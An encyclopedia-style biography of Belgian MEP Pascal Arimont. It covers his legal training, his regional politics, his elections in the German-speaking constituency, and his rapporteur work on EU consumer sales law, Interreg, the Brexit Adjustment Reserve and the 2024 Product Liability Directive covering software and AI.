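# Pascal Arimont: Belgian lawyer and Member of the European Parliament

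## Legal training, regional politics and election to the European Parliament

Pascal Arimont, born on 25 September 1974, is a Belgian lawyer and politician who has represented Belgium's German-speaking Community in the European Parliament since July 2014. The Community is a self-governing area of fewer than 80,000 people on the German border, with its own parliament and government. Arimont belongs to its Christian democratic party, the Christlich Soziale Partei (CSP), and to the centre-right EPP Group, the largest group in the European Parliament. His best-known work outside eastern Belgium is the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which brings software and AI systems under EU rules on defective products and on which he was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators. Voters re-elected him for a third term in June 2024, and he still holds the seat. On 3 December 2026 the German-language public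 broadcaster BRF reported on an event about skilled trades that he had helped to organise in the Parliament in Brussels, in *Pascal Arimont wirbt im EU-Parlament für mehr Anerkennung des Handwerks*.

### Studies and legal practice

Arimont grew up in Born, a village in the municipality of Amel, and studied classics before law. The Parliament of the German-speaking Community's profile *Pascal Arimont* lists a licentiate in classical philology from the University of Liège in 1996 (the licentiate was the main Belgian university degree before the master's replaced it) and a master's degree in European studies from RWTH Aachen, just across the German border, in 1998. He completed the candidature in law, the first stage of the old Belgian law degree, at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in 1999 and the licentiate in law at the Université catholique de Louvain in Louvain-la-Neuve in 2002. Liège and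 Louvain-la-Neuve teach in French, Aachen in German and the Vrije Universiteit in Dutch, so he had studied in all three of Belgium's official languages before he began to practise law.

From 1998 to 2002, while studying for his law degree, Arimont worked in the European Parliament as parliamentary assistant to Mathieu Grosch, the CSP politician who had held the German-speaking seat since 1994. EU Monitor's *(Pascal) Arimont*, an entry in a Dutch database on EU politics, describes the post as assistant to the CSP group in the European Parliament. Both descriptions refer to the same job, since Grosch was the only CSP member there.

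Accounts of his legal career differ. The Parliament of the German-speaking Community lists traineeships with lawyers in Brussels and St. Vith from 2002 to 2004, and a partnership in a law firm from 2006 to 2014. The EPP Group's profile, *Pascal Arimont*, gives 2006 as the end of the traineeships and describes him in the present tense as a partner in the firm Melotte, Veiders & Arimont. EU Monitor lists him as a lawyer from 2002 to 2006 and gives no legal practice after that.

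Companyweb's *Information about Veiders Theissen & Arimont Avocats-Rechtsanwälte* dates the St. Vith firm that now trades under that name to 30 August 2006. This fits a partnership beginning in that year and makes EU Monitor's version the least likely of the three. It is plausible but unconfirmed that Arimont left in 2014, when he took up his seat in the European Parliament. The EPP Group describes the partnership in the present tense, but it uses a name that the firm has since dropped, so the text may be out of date. The firm still has "Arimont" in its name and was still filing accounts in April 2026, but law firms often keep the name of a partner who has left. He could also have stayed on after his election, since members of the European Parliament may keep outside work if they declare it.

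### Regional offices

Arimont first held elected office on the provincial council of Liège, from 2006 to 2009. The province is mostly French-speaking but includes Belgium's German-speaking municipalities. Councillors who live in those municipalities and take their oath in German also sit in the parliament of the German-speaking Community as advisory members, who can debate but not vote.

During those years, the council voted on a resolution about a new cooperation agreement that the province and the Community had negotiated, to run until 2012. Arimont was the only member to abstain, as BRF reported in *CSP-Politiker Pascal Arimont kritisiert neues Kooperationsabkommen DG*. He objected that the council had received no evaluation of the previous agreement and so could not discuss how well the two sides had carried it out. He also complained that the new text offered little beyond declarations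 of intent, and no extra money for the Community.

In June 2009 he won a full seat in the Community's parliament in Eupen. The CSP came first with 27.02 percent of the vote and 7 of the 25 seats, according to the official results in the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Wahlen DG Parlament 2009*. BRF reported that the party nevertheless stayed in opposition, as the Socialists (SP), the liberal PFF and the regionalist ProDG together held 13 seats, a majority of one. Arimont chaired the CSP's parliamentary group from 2009 to 2014 and was also one of the secretaries on the parliament's bureau, the body that runs its business. When he left for Brussels, the group chose Daniel Franzen, a 31-year-old schoolteacher, to succeed him, and described the choice as a change of generation, according to BRF.

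Arimont stayed active in regional politics after moving to the European Parliament. The Community's member of the European Parliament is also an advisory member of the Community's own parliament, and he used this position to keep criticising the regional government. In one BRF interview he accused it of lacking new initiatives and hesitating over care insurance, and demanded that it tell the hospitals what health reform would mean for them. In a speech to 220 guests as president of the CSP, he called for more childcare places, affordable care for the elderly and a greater effort on French, which he thought people in the Community were speaking less and less well. According to BRF, he also urged the political centre to stand for reliability and common sense against the extremes.

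### A constituency with one seat

Belgium elects 22 members of the European Parliament through three electoral colleges, divided by language. The Dutch-speaking college fills 13 seats and the French-speaking college 8, both in proportion to the parties' votes. The German-speaking college, created in 1994, fills one. A single seat cannot be divided proportionally, so the list with the most votes wins it, as in a first-past-the-post contest between parties.

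A voter can endorse a party's list as a whole or mark names on it. Those marks can change which candidates are elected in a larger college, but they hardly matter in the German-speaking college, where there is only one seat and each party puts up one candidate. The official list in elections.fgov.be's *Europa-, Föderal und Regionalwahlen vom 9. Juni 2024* (2024) shows that Arimont was the CSP's only candidate in 2024 and that the other names on its list were substitutes. The preference votes are still a fair measure of a candidate's personal standing.

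Grosch did not run again in 2014, and the CSP put forward Arimont, his former assistant. The table gives the vote shares, in percent, for that election and the next two.

| List | 2014 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP (Christian democrats) | 30.4 | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| ProDG (regionalists) | 13.2 | 13.1 | 16.4 |
| PFF (liberals) | 16.0 | 11.5 | 13.6 |
| Vivant | 8.6 | 11.2 | 12.2 |
| SP (Socialists) | 15.1 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
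| Ecolo (Greens) | 16.7 | 16.4 | 11.1 |

Arimont first won the seat with the lowest winning share the CSP had ever had in this college, two percentage points below Grosch's last result and twelve below his best, in 2004. The win was still safe, because the almost seven in ten voters who chose other parties were split among five lists. Ecolo came second, more than 5,000 votes behind, and the PFF and the SP finished close behind Ecolo.

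According to *Paasch und Arimont buhlen um die Gunst der Pendler* (2020), a commentary on the local news site Ostbelgien Direkt, ProDG, the SP, the PFF and Ecolo had hoped to take the seat from Arimont in 2019 with the help of a proposal by the political scientist Mike Mettlen, but the attempt failed. The four parties won 52 percent of the vote between them that year, but they ran separately, and the strongest of them, Ecolo, won 16.4 percent. Arimont raised the CSP's share by four and a half points. In an interview with BRF, he compared the result to a very good end-of-year school report.

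Ostbelgien Direkt thought Oliver Paasch of ProDG, head of the Community's government, was probably the only politician in the region who could beat Arimont in 2024, but ProDG ran Liesa Scholzen. The other lead candidates were Sacha Brandt for the PFF, Alain Mertes for Vivant, Charles Servaty for the SP and Shqiprim Thaqi for Ecolo. BRF's *Ausgezählte Büros* lists 15,169 votes for the CSP and 7,134 for ProDG in the full count. Arimont's preference votes rose from 8,992 in 2019 to 11,035, meaning that nearly three in four CSP voters marked his name.

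More people marked Arimont's name than voted for his party's list in the regional parliament election held the same day. The CSP received 7,920 of 40,047 valid votes in that election, or about 20 percent, according to the official figures on elections.fgov.be. The electorates differed because 16- and 17-year-olds could vote for the European Parliament for the first time, a change that Arimont had at first doubted and then came to support. But only about 3,400 more valid votes were cast in the European election, too few to explain the gap. Arimont had been nervous, and told BRF that ProDG's "fantastic" regional result had made him wonder whether it would carry over. It did not, and a large part of his majority seems to consist of people who prefer another party to run the Community.

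In his 2024 programme, the CSP's *Ich möchte Ostbelgien weiterhin mit vollem Einsatz in Europa vertreten!*, Arimont writes that more than 10,000 people in eastern Belgium work in Germany or Luxembourg and that the German-speaking Community makes heavy use of EU regional funds. He also argues that many EU laws suit people in big cities better than people in the countryside. For example, he writes, people who may no longer drive a petrol car and cannot afford an electric one can take the bus or the underground in a city but are stranded in a village. He adds that belonging to Parliament's strongest group makes it quite possible to influence legislation. This is the important claim for the only member from a very small constituency, and whether it holds depends on how Parliament divides up its work.

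### How Parliament negotiates a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts almost every EU law. Under the ordinary procedure, a draft becomes law only if the Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, adopt the same text. Parliament has some 700 members, too many to negotiate as a body, so it leaves the detail to about twenty standing committees, each with its own field.

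A proposal goes to the committee responsible for its subject. The political groups there bid for it with points, which they receive in proportion to their size, and the winning group names one of its members as rapporteur. The rapporteur drafts Parliament's position as amendments to the Commission's text. Each of the other groups can appoint a shadow rapporteur, who follows the proposal, proposes amendments and negotiates compromises with the rapporteur that a majority can support. If a proposal clearly falls within the remits of two committees, they can handle it jointly, with a co-rapporteur from each.

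Once the committee has voted, the rapporteur has a mandate to negotiate unless the full Parliament objects. Negotiations take place in trilogues, which are closed meetings between Parliament's team, the Commission and the Council. The government holding the rotating presidency speaks for the Council. The parties usually work from a four-column table showing the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the text agreed so far. When the fourth column is full, they have a provisional deal, which Parliament and the Council then each vote on. A regulation applies directly throughout the EU, while a directive requires every member state to write the rules into its own law by a deadline.

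The rapporteur therefore writes Parliament's first draft and takes part in the negotiations until the end, a role most ministers from small countries never have in any EU law. But a rapporteur needs a majority in committee and again in the full Parliament, and the EPP Group has never had one alone. After the 2019 election, as BRF noted, even the EPP and the Social Democrats together fell short and needed liberal or Green votes. The final text is a compromise, so a rapporteur's name on a law is poor evidence of who wrote a given clause. Comparing Parliament's amendments with the Commission's draft and the adopted text is a better guide.

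### Committees from 2014 to July 2024

Members' committee seats largely determine which laws they can negotiate. Full members vote in every meeting, while substitutes may speak and take on files but vote only in place of an absent full member from the same group.

Arimont has sat on the Committee on Regional Development (REGI) since he entered Parliament. The committee deals with EU funding for regions and the conditions for receiving it, which makes it an obvious choice for a member from a border area that draws heavily on that funding. He was a vice-chair from 2017 to 2019 and again from November 2023.

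He also worked on private law through his other committees. He started as a substitute on the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), which handles the rules on selling goods and services across the EU, and was a full member from September 2017 to July 2019. In March 2021 he joined the Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI), whose field includes civil law and liability, and as a member he negotiated the Product Liability Directive. He left JURI in July 2024, when Parliament re-formed its committees after the election, but stayed on REGI.

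## Laws on consumer sales, cross-border regions and Brexit aid, 2015 to 2021

Before his work on product liability, Arimont was Parliament's rapporteur for three laws. IMCO gave him the first, on consumer sales, in February 2016, when he was still a substitute there. He handled the other two, on funding for border regions and aid after Brexit, for REGI.

### The Sale of Goods Directive

A 1999 directive gave buyers of faulty goods a claim against the seller, but it set only a minimum, and many countries gave buyers more. Arimont listed the differences in his draft report, which the European Parliament (2016) published that November. The seller's guarantee, the period in which the seller is liable for defects, lasted two years in 23 of the 28 member states and three in Sweden, while Finland and the Netherlands tied it to the product's expected lifetime. The guarantee covers only defects that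 existed at delivery, which a buyer can rarely prove. In 25 countries the law therefore presumed that a defect appearing in the first six months had existed at delivery, unless the seller proved otherwise. Poland applied this presumption for a year, and France and Portugal for two.

A trader who targets customers in another member state has to follow that country's consumer rules, so differences between national rules cost money, especially for small firms. The European Commission (2015) proposed full harmonisation, which would stop countries from giving buyers either less or more protection than the EU rules. But the proposal covered only online and other distance sales, so a kettle bought from a retailer's website would have come with different rights from the same kettle bought in the retailer's shop.

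Arimont proposed one set of rules for all consumer sales, and IMCO members from every political group supported the idea. Governments also had doubts about splitting the rules, according to the Council of the European Union's *Amended proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament* (2018). In October 2017, the Commission replaced its proposal with one that also covered shops.

He was less keen on new rights for buyers. The Commission wanted a two-year presumption everywhere, but Arimont cut it to six months, arguing that there was no clear sign that existing rights were ineffective. Under full harmonisation, this would have shortened the presumption by eighteen months for buyers in France and Portugal. He also removed a new right to cancel a purchase over a minor defect. Software built into goods would mostly fall under a parallel law on digital content, for which Parliament had other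 rapporteurs. He presented all this as a starting point for a compromise, and much of it changed.

| | Commission, 2015 | Arimont's draft, 2016 | IMCO, 2018 | Directive, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales covered | Online and other distance sales | All consumer sales | All consumer sales | All consumer sales |
| Seller's guarantee | Two years | Two years | Two years, but countries with longer periods keep them | At least two years |
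| Defect presumed to date from delivery | Two years | Six months | One year | One year, or two if a country so chooses |
| Software built into goods | Covered if secondary to the item's main function | Left to the digital content law, unless the fault is in the hardware | Left out | Covered, with a duty to supply updates |

IMCO adopted its text on 22 February 2018 by 29 votes to 4, with 4 abstentions (European Parliament, 2018). Negotiators reached a deal on 29 January 2019. According to EUbusiness, it followed the Council's position on guarantee periods and the burden of proof. Ministers had already insisted in June 2018 that this directive should cover smart goods. Of Arimont's main points, the deal kept the extension to all sales and the exclusion of minor defects. Parliament approved it on 26 March 2019 by 629 votes to 29, with 6 abstentions, and the Council followed on 15 April. Member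 states have had to apply the rules since 1 January 2022, according to a later update of *Consumer sale of goods* (Šajn, 2017).

### A television that stops receiving updates

The main new requirement was to supply updates for "goods with digital elements", meaning items that need software or an online service to perform their functions.

Suppose a shop advertises a smart television with a particular video app, and fifteen months after a customer buys it, the app stops working because the manufacturer no longer updates the software. The preamble to *Directive (EU) 2019/771 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) gives a very similar example, in which the app is part of the sale because it was advertised, even if another company supplies it. A game that the customer later buys from an app store would fall under a separate contract.

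The shop must therefore ensure that the customer receives the updates that keep the television working as promised, although in practice it depends on the manufacturer for them. If the software was supplied once, with the set, the duty lasts for as long as a buyer can reasonably expect. That is normally at least the length of the guarantee, and can be longer for security updates. If the contract provides for a continuous service, the duty lasts two years, or as long as the service if that is longer. The customer has no right to new features. The shop is not liable if it told her about an update and the consequences of not installing it, and she still didn't install it, unless poor instructions were the reason.

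She can first ask for a free repair, which here means a working update, or a free replacement. The shop can refuse her choice only if it is impossible or disproportionately expensive. If the shop fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time, she can have the price reduced or, unless the defect is minor, return the set for a refund. If the television is worth a quarter less without the app, the price reduction would be €200.

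The presumption matters more for an ordinary fault. If the screen fails in month ten, the shop has to prove that it was sound at delivery. If it fails in month eighteen, the customer has to prove that it was faulty at delivery, unless her country has chosen the two-year presumption. Under the current text of *Directive (EU) 2019/771 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2019), a buyer who has an item repaired under the guarantee also gets a single 12-month extension, a rule that has applied since 31 July 2026.

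All of these are contract claims that the buyer has against the seller. The buyer can obtain a working television or money up to the price paid, and does not have to show that the seller was careless or that anyone suffered harm.

If a television catches fire, burns the furniture and injures a visitor, the Sale of Goods Directive deals only with the television. IMCO had wanted to oblige member states to lay down detailed rules on damages for economic loss, but the final text leaves damages to national law. Product liability law covers the burnt furniture and the injury. It is aimed mainly at the manufacturer, and an injured person can rely on it without having bought anything, so the visitor does not need a contract with the shop. Arimont later negotiated a reform that extended this law to harm caused by software.

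### Objections from consumer groups and business

BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, had welcomed the two-year presumption that Arimont's draft removed. In *Disappointing vote puts some consumer rights up for the chop* (2018), BEUC's director general, Monique Goyens, asked how consumers would understand that the EU was taking away some of their rights. The committee's text would have halved the presumption in France and Portugal. It would also have ended the free choice of remedies in Portugal, Greece, Slovenia and Latvia, where buyers could ask for their money back without first accepting a repair. Members had also rejected calls to match the guarantee to a product's lifespan.

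The deal partly addressed this by letting France and Portugal keep their two-year period and other countries adopt it. BEUC's *EU concludes reform with stronger guarantee rights for consumers in future* (2019) praised the right to updates but named one remaining drawback, the loss of the free choice of remedies in Greece, Portugal and Slovenia.

Retailers made the opposite complaint. Their federation, EuroCommerce, said that the Council's version kept major national differences and would not reduce barriers to online trade, according to Das (2018) in *Retailers Disappointed With Council's Approach To Rules On Sales Of Goods*. Arimont defended the final deal in the European Parliament's *Consumer protection*, saying that common rules gave businesses legal certainty and helped very small companies win a share of online trade alongside giants such as Amazon. The retailers were right about time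 limits, since a shop selling across borders still has to check how long the guarantee and the presumption last in each country. But the order of remedies, which had shown some of the widest differences in Arimont's list, is now much the same everywhere.

Manufacturers and software companies objected to the duty to provide updates. In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the proposed Sales of Goods Directive* (2019), issued eight days before the deal, they argued that a guarantee concerns an item's condition when it is sold, so a duty to maintain that condition through later updates does not fit. They added that goods can spend a long time in a warehouse before they are sold. The preamble counters that the seller or software supplier can still reach the goods over the internet, and that without updates they may stop working as they did on the first day.

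If there had to be a duty to provide updates, the industry groups wanted it to last for a "reasonable period". The Council preferred a flat two years for software supplied once, because courts would otherwise need years to settle what buyers of each type of product may expect. The negotiators decided that updates must continue for as long as a buyer can reasonably expect them. This protects the owner of an expensive television better than a fixed cut-off, but in the third year neither the owner nor the shop can be sure whether updates are still due.

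### Interreg, 2021–2027

Interreg is the part of the EU's regional funding reserved for cooperation between countries. National programmes tend to stop at the border, even where people cross it in their daily lives. Through Interreg, neighbouring countries set up a joint programme, and partners from both sides apply together for projects such as a bus line or a shared training centre. Other strands of Interreg support cooperation over larger areas and exchanges between regions that are not neighbours.

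Cross-border cooperation was a fitting subject for Arimont, whose constituents often work in Germany or Luxembourg. In the EPP Group's *European Parliament wants more Regional Cooperation* (2019), he called Interreg an important symbol against isolation. In the plenary debate, he presented cross-border cooperation as the opposite of Brexit.

The Commission's 2018 proposal provided about €8 billion, in 2018 prices, for the seven years from 2021. Arimont's report raised this to €11.17 billion and gave a larger share to cross-border projects. Parliament backed it on 16 January 2019 by 570 votes to 80, with 25 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament increases Interreg post-2020 envelope to more than €11 billion*. Talks with the Council had not begun when Parliament confirmed its position on 26 March, shortly before the European elections.

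A provisional deal in December 2020 set the funding at €8 billion, with none of the extra €3.17 billion Parliament had sought. As rapporteur, Arimont had little influence over this figure because it depended on the EU's seven-year budget, which every government must approve. He had more influence over the spending rules. In the EPP Group's *Interreg will continue to strengthen border regions* (2020), he pointed to simpler procedures and a provision that lets up to 20 percent of Interreg resources go to small project funds, which support modest schemes and meetings between people on either side of a border.

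For a community as small as Arimont's, this may be worth more than a larger total, since a music society or village museum can hardly manage a full-sized EU project. But the 20 percent is a ceiling, and how much of it reaches small applicants depends on the individual programmes. Parliament also gave the law its final approval late, on 23 June 2021, almost three years after negotiations began and nearly six months into the funding period.

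### The Brexit Adjustment Reserve

Arimont's third file moved much faster. On 25 December 2020, a week before the United Kingdom left the single market, the Commission proposed a reserve of €5 billion in 2018 prices (€5.4 billion in current prices) for the countries, regions and industries that stood to lose most. REGI's group coordinators made Arimont rapporteur on 14 January 2021, and he said he wanted a deal before the Portuguese presidency of the Council ended in June.

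The difficult question was how to divide the money. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2021), the final method has three factors: a country's trade with the United Kingdom, its dependence on fishing in British waters, and the population of its maritime regions bordering the United Kingdom. REGI substantially rewrote the Commission's method to match the position that the governments had already taken in the Council, according to Agence Europe's *Brexit adjustment reserve, MEPs revise method of resource allocation*. The committee vote on 25 May was 35 to 1, with 6 abstentions. Because the distribution was no longer in dispute, Parliament and the Council needed only one trilogue, on 17 June.

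Parliament wanted the reserve to cover costs going back to 1 July 2019, so that regions and firms that had prepared early would not lose out. It also asked for help for small firms and wanted countries that depended on British waters to spend at least 7 percent of their share on small-scale fisheries and the communities around them. L24's *Brexit Adjustment Reserve* reported that its mandate called for €4 billion in advance, half in 2021 and half in 2022, with the last €1 billion in 2025. The agreed schedule was slower, with €1.6 billion in 2021 and the rest in 2022, 2023 and 2025.

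Belgium was due to receive about €350 million, roughly 7 percent of the reserve, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament gives green light to Brexit Adjustment Reserve*. A significant part was for the fishing industry, which is on the Flemish coast, far from Arimont's constituency. Belgian exporters more broadly also had an interest, because the United Kingdom was still the country's fifth-largest export market.

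Parliament approved the regulation on 15 September 2021 by 652 votes to 32, with 11 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 28 September. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives green light to interinstitutional agreement on 'Brexit' adjustment reserve* reported that Arimont told the plenary the day before Parliament's vote that the reserve could absorb only part of the damage. He had argued throughout for quick payment with little red tape. The drawback of paying most of the money in advance is that checks on how countries have used it come largely after they have received it.

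## The Product Liability Directive and its extension to software and AI

Since 1985, manufacturers in the EU have had to pay for injuries and property damage that their defective products cause, even if they took every reasonable care. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. "Defective" here means unsafe, so a kettle that merely boils too slowly does not count.

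Software fitted these rules badly. The 1985 directive defined products as movable items and electricity, so lawyers disagreed about whether a downloaded program or an online service counted. A manufacturer could also escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the product went on the market. That is reasonable for a kettle, but an update can make a safe program dangerous years after its release. Defects were also harder to prove in software than in a product an engineer can take apart, because the records that explain why a program failed are usually held by the company that wrote it.

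Proof was already the main obstacle to claims over ordinary products. The committees' report on the reform, published in October 2023 (European Parliament, 2023), cites Commission findings that about 60 percent of product liability claims succeeded between 2000 and 2016, and that 53 percent of rejections were due to difficulty proving the defect or its link with the damage.

### The proposal Arimont inherited

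The Commission proposed a new directive on 28 September 2022, according to a briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023). The proposal listed software as a product, named AI systems among the examples, included cloud-based programs and treated developers as manufacturers. It therefore already covered software and AI when Arimont became involved on 31 January 2023, as co-rapporteur for the Legal Affairs Committee (JURI). His co-rapporteur for the Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee (IMCO) was Vlad-Marius Botoş, a Romanian liberal.

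Members disagreed most about how much a victim should have to prove. The Socialists and Greens wanted to reverse the burden of proof for complex technical products, so that the manufacturer would have to show its product was safe. In early March 2023, Commission officials again explained to members why they had not proposed this, as Table.Media's *Product liability* (2023) reported.

Arimont and Botoş were more cautious than the Commission. In the explanatory statement attached to the committees' report, they opposed a general reversal of the burden of proof and wanted courts to presume a defect only where one was "highly likely". They also saw no need to compensate people for lost data, arguing that EU data protection law already dealt with it. That argument was weak, because data protection law governs how organisations handle personal information, and a faulty program can also delete a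 novel or a music collection from its owner's computer.

The statement does not match the amendments in the same report, which cover data loss and set a much lower standard of proof. It probably dates from the draft that the committees discussed on 26 April 2023. The European Parliament's *Protokoll* (2023), the minutes of that meeting, gives the draft the same document number as the finished report, which is its second version. If so, the two men started from the position in the statement and had to accept the amendments to win a majority in the committees, where the EPP Group cast only 10 of the 35 votes.

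### Four versions of the law

The table compares the Commission's proposal with the co-rapporteurs' statement, the committees' text and the final law, the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability for defective products* (2024).

| | Commission, 2022 | Co-rapporteurs' statement | Committees, October 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and cloud services | Covered, including AI systems | No objection | Covered, with software as a service named | As in the committees' text |
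| Open-source software | Exempt outside commercial activity | Not mentioned | Exempt unless supplied for a price or for personal data | Exempt outside commercial activity |
| Loss of data | Covered unless the data are purely professional | Left out | Covered above €1,000, for non-professional data | Covered from the first euro, for non-professional data |
| Proof in complex cases | Defect or causal link "likely", and the product contributed to the damage | "Highly likely" | "Possible" | "Likely" |
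| Small software firms | No special rule | Not mentioned | Exempt if another company is liable | Liable to victims, but business customers can waive claims against them |
| Time limit for slow-appearing injuries | 15 years | Not mentioned | 30 years | 25 years |

The choice between "possible", "likely" and "highly likely" could decide many AI cases. A court could call a 30 percent chance that a program was defective possible, but hardly likely. It would probably call a 60 percent chance likely, but not highly likely. The directive gives no percentages, so judges will have to decide where the threshold lies. The final law returned to the Commission's word, "likely", but dropped the separate requirement to prove that the product had contributed to the damage. In this respect it is slightly more favourable to victims than the original proposal, and clearly more favourable than the co-rapporteurs'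 opening position.

Parliament and the Council dropped the €1,000 threshold for data claims during their talks, according to the law firm Wiggin's *EU Product Liability Directive provisional agreement reached by European Parliament and Council*. Someone who loses family photographs can claim the cost of recovering them, but two limits from the committees' text remain. The law excludes data that the owner also uses for work, and the owner can claim nothing if a free backup exists.

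The exemption for software firms with fewer than 50 staff would have helped them at victims' expense. If a small supplier's module caused an accident, the victim could have claimed only from the company that built it into a larger product. Under the final law, the victim can claim from either company. The larger company may agree by contract not to recover the money from its small supplier, which protects the supplier without reducing the victim's rights.

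Open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, kept its exemption in all three legal texts. If a volunteer publishes a free program on a public repository and a car manufacturer later builds it into a braking system, the manufacturer is liable, not the volunteer. A company that supplies software free of charge but collects users' personal data in return, for purposes other than security or compatibility, is acting commercially and does not qualify for the exemption.

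Several provisions appear in the committees' text and the final law but not in the Commission's proposal. A product now counts as defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires, not only if it lacks the safety that a person may expect. Defendants can ask for the claimant's evidence too, and courts can order either side to present its evidence in an understandable form. Some of these changes may also have had support in the Council, so they do not precisely measure Arimont's influence. In *Deal to better protect consumers from damages caused by defective products*, the European Parliament credits its own negotiators with securing compensation for non-material losses such as psychological harm, though under the final law this depends on what national law allows.

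### The dispute over standalone software

The Socialist group has claimed that the political right resisted covering standalone software, meaning programs sold on their own and not as part of a device. Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak member of the conservative ECR group, did table an amendment that would have exempted standalone software, open-source software and "new innovative software", according to Parltrack's *Activities of Eugen JURZYCA related to 2022/0302(COD)*. Parltrack lists the same amendment for his Polish colleague Kosma Złotowski. The German Socialist René Repasi tabled an amendment, also on Parltrack, that would have explicitly covered standalone software, along with "any kind of software irrespective of the mode of supply".

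The committees' text is close to Repasi's. It applies no-fault liability to software "irrespective of the mode of supply". All ten EPP members present voted for it, as did three from the far-right ID group, so the Socialists' claim is too broad as a description of the whole right. In their statement, Arimont and Botoş did not object to covering software, and Arimont told BRF after the vote that software and AI were within the directive's scope.

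The committees did soften the rules for software companies. They exempted small firms and wanted courts to consider a developer's original intent when a normally harmless program ended up in a product with higher safety expectations, such as a life-sustaining medical device. The final law contains no such instruction on intent. EPP members may have pressed for these concessions, but the concessions limited software companies' liability without removing standalone software from the law.

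The report includes a voluntary list of 28 organisations and public bodies that gave input on the draft. Of these, 22 are companies or business associations, including Google, Meta, Amazon and the appliance maker Miele. The list also includes BEUC, the consumer federation that had opposed Arimont over sales law.

### Votes and objections

The committees adopted their text on 9 October 2023 by 33 votes to 2. Jurzyca and Miroslav Radačovský, a non-attached Slovak member, voted against. In a minority position, Jurzyca and Złotowski objected that the Commission had not shown how large the problem was or whether consumers would gain overall. They also warned that reversing the burden of proof and leaving "damage" unclear could raise costs for businesses and consumers.

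Their point about costs is reasonable, since manufacturers can pass insurance costs on to buyers. But the committees had not adopted a general reversal of the burden of proof. Claimants still had to prove their case unless a presumption applied, and manufacturers could rebut every presumption. The objection was stronger against the word "possible", because almost anything is possible in complicated software, and negotiators later replaced that word.

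Arimont presented the law as a compromise. In a press release that PubAffairs Bruxelles republished as *Better protection for consumers against damages by defective products*, he said it should remain effective for victims while giving businesses the legal certainty they "deserve in a fast changing market". He told BRF that he had sought a balance between consumer protection and what manufacturers could put into practice. In his comments on AI, he treated it as another kind of product that the old rules had to accommodate.

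The European Parliament's (2023) table of negotiating positions for a trilogue on 23 October 2023 shows that the Council wanted to protect "natural persons" where the Commission had written "consumers". The final text refers to both. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 14 December, and member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 24 January 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Parliament approved it on 12 March by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions, according to Parltrack's *2022/0302(COD) Liability for defective products*.

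### A parking assistant causes a crash

Suppose a manufacturer sells a car in March 2027 with a parking assistant that uses machine learning to recognise obstacles. Two years later the manufacturer sends out an update. The following week the car reverses into a pedestrian, breaks her leg, crushes her bicycle and knocks down a garden wall.

The pedestrian can claim from the car manufacturer and, if another company supplied the defective software, from that company as well. Either may have to pay the full amount. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim from the importer. Her claim covers medical costs, lost income, the bicycle and, as far as national law allows, pain and suffering. The owner of the wall can claim too. The car's owner cannot use this law to recover the cost of the damage to the car, because the law excludes damage to the defective product itself.

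She starts with the ordinary burden of proof. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order disclosure of what the manufacturer holds, such as sensor logs and test results. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can restrict access to trade secrets. From there, several routes can spare her from proving the defect directly:

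- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The car breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. A missing event log can count if the law required one.
- The assistant malfunctioned obviously in foreseeable use, for example by accelerating towards a person in plain view.
- Proof is excessively difficult, in particular because of technical complexity, and she shows that a defect is likely.

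The last route matters most for AI. The pedestrian has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to explain how the assistant works or why its design makes the case hard to prove. An expert might show that the car reliably stopped for pedestrians before the update and that other cars began failing to stop for them afterward. The court could then presume the defect. If a defect is established and the injury is of a kind it typically causes, the court also presumes the causal link.

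The manufacturer can respond with evidence that the driver had switched the assistant off, which would show that the fault did not cause the damage. It can no longer defend itself by showing that the car was safe when it left the factory, because the fault came from an update under its control. The same applies if the fault is a missing safety update that the manufacturer could have supplied, although it may escape liability if it did supply one and the car's owner never installed it. Unlike the Sale of Goods Directive, the directive does not create a duty to provide updates.

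A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that even the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. This defence is likely to cause disputes over AI, because a company might argue that nobody could have predicted what a learning system would do. Under the preamble, however, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The defence and the preamble are compatible if unpredictability is a known risk of such a design, but the courts have yet to decide this. Member states may withdraw the defence for particular types of product if they can justify it.

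If the pedestrian stepped behind the car while looking at her phone, the court may reduce her compensation. A hacker's involvement would not reduce it, provided the car was defective. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right normally ends in March 2037, ten years after the car went on the market, and an ordinary update does not restart that period.

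A case would be harder to decide if a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine. The directive counts an AI system as a product but not information, and its preamble excludes the content of e-books and media files. A court would have to decide whether the wrong dose was merely information or the result of an unsafe product.

### Transposition

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write them into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so both sets of rules will be in use for years.

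Germany is among the countries that have acted on the directive. Its justice ministry presented a draft law in September 2025, according to *Product liability extended* by the German chambers of commerce (DIHK), which expect people to become more willing to sue. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

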